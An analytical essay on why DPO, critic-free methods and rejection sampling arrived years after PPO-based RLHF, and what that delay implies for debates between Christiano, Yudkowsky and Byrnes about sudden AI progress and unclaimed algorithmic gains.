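The people who developed PPO and preference learning for games and simulated robots also applied them to language models. Alec Radford co-wrote both the PPO paper and the 2019 paper on language models. Christiano, who had led the 2017 work on human comparisons, co-wrote the 2019 paper and the InstructGPT paper. John Schulman, first author of the PPO paper, also worked on InstructGPT.

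Ziegler and colleagues also reused existing code, an OpenAI program called PPO2, and kept most of its default settings. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, later worked on Anthropic's first RLHF assistant, which also used PPO. Ahmadian and colleagues open their paper with Abraham Maslow's remark that someone whose only tool is a hammer will treat everything as a nail. They say that PPO became the standard method because the most influential early RLHF papers had used it.

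Starting with PPO was still reasonable, because a team testing whether human feedback can improve a language model already has many things that might go wrong, and a familiar optimizer adds fewer. Inheritance explains that first choice better than it explains PPO's continued use in the following years, when its usefulness on text was established and someone could have tried removing parts. PPO lasted that long only because few people had a strong reason to check whether those parts were needed.

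Inheritance also helps explain why DPO came late. Researchers who thought of RLHF as a reinforcement-learning problem looked for better reinforcement-learning algorithms. In March 2022, Ouyang and colleagues named several alternatives to their method, including expert iteration, imitating some of the answers in their comparison data, and constrained optimization. None was a loss that trains the policy directly on preference pairs.

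### Models and data for outsiders

University researchers and small companies couldn't easily work on RLHF until they had capable open models and human preference data. All three experiments in the DPO paper used public models and data, which helps show when this constraint eased.

| DPO experiment | Starting model | Source of preferences | Feasible from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | GPT-2-large, 2019 | sentiment classifier | 2019 |
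| Reddit summaries | GPT-J, May 2021 | OpenAI's comparisons, 2020 | 2021 |
| Dialogue | Pythia-2.8B, 2023 | Anthropic's comparisons, 2022 | 2022, with GPT-J instead of Pythia |

Everything the film-review test needed was available in 2019, and the derivation needed no model. OpenAI also released its RLHF code that year for the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, with some of its human labels. So a lack of resources did not prevent anyone from discovering DPO, though it did limit the number of people who might have been looking.

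That number grew quickly in the spring of 2023. *Life after DPO* (Lambert, 2024) lists four open chat models released between 13 March and 12 April. On 15 April, the OpenAssistant project released 161,443 messages with 461,292 quality ratings, the work of more than 13,500 volunteers. StableVicuna, which Lambert calls the first RLHF model among these open releases, followed at the end of the month and used PPO. DPO appeared a month later. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert recalls that many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF at the time, and that most open models described as aligned had received only supervised fine-tuning.

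The Stanford team must have started work on DPO before most of these releases, so the releases can't have prompted it. They do show that outsiders were only beginning to try RLHF when DPO, a simpler version, arrived, so for them it was hardly late.

Open models mattered even more for rejection sampling on reasoning problems, because a model has to solve some problems before it can learn from its solutions. STaR came out in March 2022, ten months after the release of GPT-J, the model it used.

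### How much a funded team could save

Simplifying InstructGPT's training would have saved OpenAI little computation or memory. Removing reinforcement learning would have cut total computation, including pretraining, by less than 2%, and removing only the critic would have cut the memory needed for the largest model by about 3%.

A critic can also reduce the number of answers the model has to generate, but that was not a strong reason for OpenAI to keep one. InstructGPT generated about eight answers per prompt over the whole run. If OpenAI had generated those eight answers together, it could have used their average reward as a baseline without generating any more text, although each batch would have contained fewer different prompts.

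OpenAI simplified the part of the pipeline that caused it the most trouble. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues collected human labels while the policy was training and retrained the reward model along the way. A bug in any of these tasks could stop the whole run, and labelers' mistakes often went unnoticed until training was over. The team decided to collect labels in batches in future and to keep the reward model frozen while the policy trained. The optimizer was not the main source of the trouble, so they had no pressing reason to replace it.

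The groups behind the simpler methods had more to gain from simplifying. The Stanford team got part of its computing from a university research centre, and *Outstanding Research Without Massive Compute*, a letter in a newsletter praising DPO, used the team's work as an example of what universities can do with modest resources. Ahmadian and colleagues at Cohere listed PPO's need to keep four networks in memory as its first problem and the specialist skill needed to tune it as its second. DeepSeek's critic would have been about as large as its policy, so removing it saved far more than 3%.

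Large companies adopted simpler methods too, as Google did with Gemma and Meta with Llama 3.1, but having plenty of money made the search for such methods less urgent. Lambert cites estimates that post-training was still a minor expense in early 2024.

### Time spent on debugging

A simple idea can take a long time to get working. When a training run fails, the result often looks the same whether the idea is bad, the code has a bug, or one setting is wrong. The DPO loss takes only a few lines of code, and Rafailov and colleagues published it in full. Even so, users spent more than four months working out what data and settings to use before Zephyr-β made the method popular.

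Reinforcement learning had a particularly bad reputation. Meta wrote in its Llama 2 report, which Lambert quotes, that reinforcement learning had "seemed a somewhat shadowy field" to language researchers, though Meta went on to find it effective.

Failed attempts might also have put people off simpler methods. Unlikelihood training, a method from 2019, makes wanted text more likely and unwanted text less likely. On preference pairs, this amounts to DPO without its weighting factor, and omitting that factor can make the model degenerate. Anyone who tried it before 2023 might have concluded that a reward model was necessary. This is speculation, since researchers seldom publish failures of this kind.

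Debugging explains a delay of months more easily than one of years. The Stanford team reported that it barely had to tune DPO in its own experiments. Debugging is a good explanation for the gap between DPO's publication and its adoption, but it explains the years before publication only if several groups tried something similar and gave up.

### The later importance of checkable tasks

Critic-free methods and rejection sampling are especially convenient when a program can check whether an answer is right. Lambert dates the arrival of verifiable rewards in the main training recipes to 2024. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 that September, and DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025. Before then, most developers were training chat models on human preferences, which a program can't check in this way.

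By 2015, however, researchers were already using automatic rewards for text. They trained models directly on BLEU and ROUGE, which score a translation or summary by how many words and phrases it shares with a reference text. These are poor measures of quality, and Ziegler and colleagues gave the weakness of such rewards as a reason to learn from people instead. But a poor reward is enough for comparing two training algorithms, and the captioning researchers had used one that way.

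The dates of the new methods don't fit this explanation well either. Ahmadian and colleagues tested RLOO only on human preference data, DeepSeekMath trained GRPO against a reward model, and DPO doesn't need a checker. Checkable tasks made GRPO famous after it was published, but they don't explain why a critic-free method for chat models didn't appear until 2024.

### What companies knew but did not publish

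Publication dates show when the public learned of a method. A company may have used it earlier, so the delays in the table are upper limits on how long the discovery took.

Rejection sampling is the clearest example. Ouyang and colleagues wrote in March 2022 that one "could" try imitating a subset of the answers in their comparison data. That same year, OpenAI was selling text-davinci-002, which it had trained in much this way. It disclosed the method in its documentation rather than in a paper.

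The record for critic-free methods is also incomplete. Google released Gemma in the same month that the GRPO and RLOO papers appeared, so it must have chosen its variant of REINFORCE before either was published. Ahmadian and colleagues mention concurrent work from 2023 that generated extra samples to reduce noise. At least four groups therefore had similar ideas at about the same time, and others may have kept theirs private.

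No comparable trace of DPO exists before May 2023. Ouyang and colleagues didn't include it in their list of alternatives, which suggests that OpenAI's alignment team didn't have it in early 2022. This is weak evidence, since a company has little reason to list its best unpublished idea. Meta provides slightly better evidence. It was still using PPO for Llama 2 in July 2023 and switched only after DPO had been published, so one large, well-funded laboratory apparently hadn't found the method on its own.

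### Ranking the explanations

In this table, 1 marks the most important explanation for each method, and a dash means the explanation has little or no bearing on it. The ranking is a judgement based on the dates, since no experiment could settle it.

| Explanation | DPO | GRPO and RLOO | Rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded teams had little to save | 1 | 2 | – |
| Outsiders lacked models and data | 2 | 4 | 1 |
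| Teams inherited PPO | 3 | 1 | – |
| Simple ideas need debugging | 4 | – | – |
| REINFORCE had failed before | – | 3 | – |
| Checkable tasks came later | – | 5 | 2 |

OpenAI had all the parts of DPO in 2019 but didn't combine them. It had the models, data and skill to do so, which leaves a lack of need as the explanation. Outsiders had the need, but most weren't working on RLHF until 2022 or 2023, and DPO followed within months of their starting. Chance may also have played a part. The derivation is short, but someone still had to think of using the formula in reverse, and we can't tell from a single discovery how likely that was in any given year.

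The main explanation for the late arrival of critic-free methods is that language-model researchers inherited PPO. Image-captioning researchers knew of the same difficulties with REINFORCE but had no attachment to PPO, and they were training without a critic by 2016. If past failures had been the main obstacle, they should have held back captioning too. PPO then stayed in use partly because dropping the critic saved little at first. The critic became a serious expense when smaller groups began to train models with critics as large as the policy, and within about a year several of those groups had dropped it.

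Rejection sampling was barely late. Researchers were training models to imitate rewarded answers in 2016, and OpenAI used the idea in a commercial product before it released ChatGPT. Its use on written reasoning came late because it required a model that could already solve some of the problems and a reliable way to check the answers. In 2021, GPT-J gave outside researchers a model that met the first requirement, and STaR followed in 2022.

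## What the delay says about unclaimed gains in a well-funded field

OpenAI had every part of DPO in 2019, yet nobody published the method until 2023. That gap bears on a dispute about how suddenly AI might advance. One side argues, as economists do about bargains in the stock market, that if many well-paid people are searching for improvements, someone will already have found the large, cheap ones. The rest are small or expensive, so progress comes in modest steps and no team pulls far ahead. If this argument is wrong, a small group could one day, with little warning, find a cheap method that makes its systems far more capable than anyone else's.

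### Christiano and Yudkowsky in 2021

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the question in a written conversation about *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano's 2018 essay. Paul Christiano helped develop RLHF. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone.

Christiano expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year, partly because he thought leading projects "have picked the low hanging fruit". Yudkowsky gave the counterexample of a system that fails until somebody tells its builders about batch normalization, a technique that stabilizes training. Christiano replied that this happens all the time to individual projects but not to the state of the art.

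He did expect easy gains in neglected areas, and he used this to explain the success of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Individual programmers had set the standard in Go until a large laboratory took up the problem. He thought that by the time AI became very powerful, there would be too much investment for such easy gains to remain.

Yudkowsky denied that investment is spread so evenly across a field. Many companies were investing billions in better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but no other medium-sized team with a large company's chips was attempting a system like it. He argued that advances often come where investment "wasn't dense enough to guarantee overlap". He also objected that Christiano's picture allowed for none of what the investor Peter Thiel calls "secrets", things that people could find out but few yet know, on the path to powerful AI.

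When Christiano and Yudkowsky continued the discussion, Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned Atari games from 100,000 frames of play. DeepMind had put substantial effort into such systems, so on Christiano's view no large gain in efficiency should have remained. But Yudkowsky couldn't easily establish how many frames DeepMind's MuZero would have needed, so the size of the gain was unclear.

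### The 2025 exchange about an undiscovered method

In *Foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement* (2025), Steven Byrnes argued that a learning method far more powerful than today's language models remains undiscovered, and that the human cortex proves such a method is possible. He conceded that very profitable technologies are seldom possible for many years before anyone builds them. His exceptions included Bitcoin, wheeled suitcases and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions.

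Byrnes also pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, which had resisted proof despite a million-dollar prize, to suggest that a problem can be that hard and still have an elegant solution. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic proved it, working with the company's model Claude. The proof takes 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). A shorter proof may exist, but for now DPO, whose derivation takes a few lines, is a better example of what Byrnes had in mind.

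One detailed reply to Byrnes argued that a weaker version of the method would come first, that developers would combine it with language models, and that improving it would take time and very large clusters. It noted that the core of a modern language model would fit in a 30-page guide, yet reaching today's models took years of research. The reply set aside the argument that someone would already have found the method.

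DPO's later history resembles that account. Its users had to find workable learning rates, and some then added imitation terms to the loss, newly generated answers and even a reward model. Byrnes replied that a new method might do nothing impressive until it is perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of work from superhuman ability, so its weak versions would give no useful warning. DPO can't settle that point, because it worked well from the start and never led to superhuman ability.

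### How large the gains were

DPO supports the expectation of sudden advances, because well-funded teams had apparently missed an idea that was short and took few resources to test. The strength of this evidence depends on how much they missed. The table compares each method with the original PPO pipeline in the four senses of "simpler", using the 7-billion-parameter example for memory.

| Method | Code and tuning | Memory | Total computation | Results |
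|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on fixed pairs | much simpler | 126 GB instead of 252 | lower, because it needs no sampling | close to PPO on general tests, behind training on fresh answers |
| GRPO and RLOO | simpler, though long answers required repairs | 140 GB instead of 252 | lower per training step, sometimes more sampling | about level with well-tuned PPO on short tasks |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | simplest | 112 GB at peak instead of 252 | wastes the answers it discards | usually somewhat behind GRPO |

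The reliable gains are in ease of use and memory, and are roughly twofold. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a twofold saving equals about eight months of ordinary progress, and a tenfold saving a little over two years.

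Even eight months is an overestimate, because the saving was in memory rather than computation and applied only to post-training. Dropping reinforcement learning from InstructGPT would have saved less than 2% of the total computation, equal to about a week of progress at the same rate.

None of the three methods clearly gave models an ability that well-tuned PPO couldn't have given them. The closest to a large improvement was Zephyr's win over a much larger chat model, but the two also had different base models and different data. Adoption was gradual too, and Meta's published recipes didn't drop PPO until 14 months after DPO appeared.

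The comparisons may still understate how much DPO's ease of use helped. If Lambert is right that DPO let developers test new data much faster, and that data mattered more than the algorithm, then DPO also helped developers build better data sets, a benefit that comparisons using fixed data can't measure.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the question of a jump

DeepSeek-R1 is the best candidate for a jump in ability. Its predecessor, R1-Zero, gained 55 points on AIME 2024 in a single training run with GRPO, though the algorithm may not account for the whole gain.

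DeepSeek's other results suggest that the base model mattered much more than the algorithm. A much smaller Qwen base trained with GRPO scored 24 points lower than R1-Zero, whereas well-tuned PPO came close to GRPO when both trained the same model. R1-Zero also needed rewards that a program could check.

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems, applied at length to a strong base model, produced the jump. This combination supports Yudkowsky's side better than DPO does. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says that reasoning improved efficiency much more than most other innovations did. Answer checkers and policy gradients were both available years earlier, but nobody has shown that the base models of 2022 would have responded similarly. The gain may have gone unclaimed for years, or it may have become available only when base models got good enough.

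OpenAI was the first company to claim the gain, but it did not keep a long lead, since DeepSeek and others followed o1 within months. Epoch AI puts R1's training at $4\times10^{24}$ operations and guesses $4\times10^{25}$ for o1. The guess assumes that o1 was built on GPT-4o and that post-training used relatively little compute, so the tenfold difference is mostly in pretraining and provides little evidence about GRPO.

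### A funded field with a neglected corner

Christiano and Yudkowsky both thought that easy gains remain where few people are looking. They disagreed about whether the path to very powerful AI would go through such a neglected area.

Post-training was a neglected place in 2019, and arguably still in 2022, because well-funded companies had so little to save there. The delay therefore counts against the idea that funding a field gets every part of it searched. It doesn't count against Christiano's narrower claim, which concerned large gains that many people are competing for. (One of the near misses was his own, since he co-wrote OpenAI's 2019 paper.)

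Companies may also have good reasons to leave known ideas unused for years. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that leading laboratories won't risk new approaches while language models keep improving with scale. If scaling stalled, they would spend a few months trying proposals they already have "lying around". Epoch AI adds that a failed gamble costs more when the training run is larger. DPO's case was slightly different, because until 2023 only its parts were known.

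Later events fit the competition argument fairly well, as developers shifted their effort to the parts of training that used a lot of compute. After more groups began training chat models, at least four arrived at critic-free or similar methods at about the same time. When long agent tasks increased the compute needed for sampling, some developers brought the critic back.

People direct their effort by what they expect to matter, which is a problem for Christiano's side. In 2019 nobody could have known that post-training would grow from a small share of the leading companies' computing to more than half, as SemiAnalysis estimates it has. A part of the field can attract little search because it looks unimportant, then turn out to be decisive. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers came closer to fitting that description than DPO or the removal of the critic did.

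### How much computing a new idea needs

A small group can exploit any simple ideas that remain only if finding them takes little computation. Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including ones inherited from their predecessors, and estimated how much computation the experiments in each original paper used. About half needed no more than it took to train GPT-2, and about half would have been possible on eight H100 processors, a common type of AI chip.

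Nine of the 36 used a negligible number of operations, because they were mostly faster ways of doing the same calculation and required no full training run. Some still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, which splits a network's training state across many processors, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

The catalogue covers only pretraining, but a rough estimate suggests that DPO would fall near the low end of its compute range. Its dialogue experiment used a model with 2.8 billion parameters and 170,000 pairs. If each conversation ran to 300 tokens, one pass through the data took about $2\times10^{18}$ operations, including those for the reference model. By Barnett's count, the experiments behind the Transformer, the 2017 design that nearly all language models are based on, took $4\times10^{19}$, or about twenty times as many. The DPO figure excludes the compute used to pretrain the base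 model, which the Stanford team got for free.

However, discoveries are becoming more expensive. Among innovations that used a measurable amount of computation, that amount grew about 2.5-fold each year, much faster than chips became cheaper. If the trend continued, the median innovation would use $10^{24}$ operations in 2028, more than most universities could afford.

The most valuable ideas may also require scale. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) distinguishes improvements that already help small models from those that help only large ones. Three of the first kind together reduced the compute needed for a model of 165 million parameters by a factor of about 3.5. Josephson credits the Transformer, the main example of the second kind, with a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale.

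This conflicts less with Barnett's catalogue than it first seems to. The Transformer's inventors trained their models on a single machine with eight processors, so even an idea whose full value appears only at scale can be found on a small budget. A small team might discover the next one, but it would need a far larger budget to get most of the benefit. Josephson's analysis leaves out RLHF and DPO, which often involve smaller models but many experiments, so neither study directly measures the cost of discoveries in post-training.

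### Whether clever methods close a gap

If cheap ideas often brought large gains, laboratories with less computing power should sometimes overtake those with more. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI concludes that better methods probably can't make up such a difference.

The argument depends on who benefits from a new method. GRPO is one of its examples of good research by a poorer laboratory, but DeepSeek published it, so anyone could use it. If a method makes every laboratory twice as efficient, a tenfold gap between them stays tenfold. Richer laboratories can also run more experiments and use higher pay to attract researchers.

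Removing the critic helped small teams, whose critics were often as large as their policies, more than it would have helped OpenAI. It let more groups take part in post-training, but it was far from enough for them to overtake the leaders.

Copying has similar limits. A group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-folding system, within seven months of its release. But the leader keeps improving during those months and can copy in return. Epoch AI expects the most from training on a stronger model's answers, which might make a tenfold gap several times smaller. Someone else has to build the stronger model first, so this method can help a developer catch up but can't by itself produce a surprise leader.

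### What three successes cannot show

This history includes DPO, critic-free training and rejection sampling because they worked and became famous. The published record would look much the same whether researchers had found three of five comparable simplifications available in 2019 or three of 300, but in the second case there would be far more left to find.

Christiano allowed for selection bias when he said that a tenfold return on research wouldn't surprise him in a case "selected for working well". Barnett's computing estimates have the same bias because they cover published successes and leave out failed experiments. If one idea in 50 works and each takes the same amount of computing to test, finding a success takes 50 times the listed amount. Barnett suggests interviewing researchers to find out how much computing their failures used.

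Li's test of 20 variants of the DPO loss is rare in including the failures, and the lack of a clear winner suggests that no easy improvements remain close to DPO. But all 20 variants start from the same idea, and a similar survey of PPO variants in 2022 could have found no improvements even though DPO was still waiting to be discovered.

The delays are a selected sample too, and the selection biases them in both directions. People write histories of ideas that came surprisingly late, so the famous cases probably overstate the usual wait. But an idea that nobody has found yet has no discovery date, so the longest delays are missing from any such list.

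The size of the remaining gains is just as hard to infer. The three methods brought moderate savings, but undiscovered ideas could bring much larger ones. Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of the historical gain in pretraining efficiency to improvements that depend on scale, nearly all of them the Transformer and its derivatives. If one idea in a hundred is that important, three ideas drawn at random will include no such idea 97% of the time.
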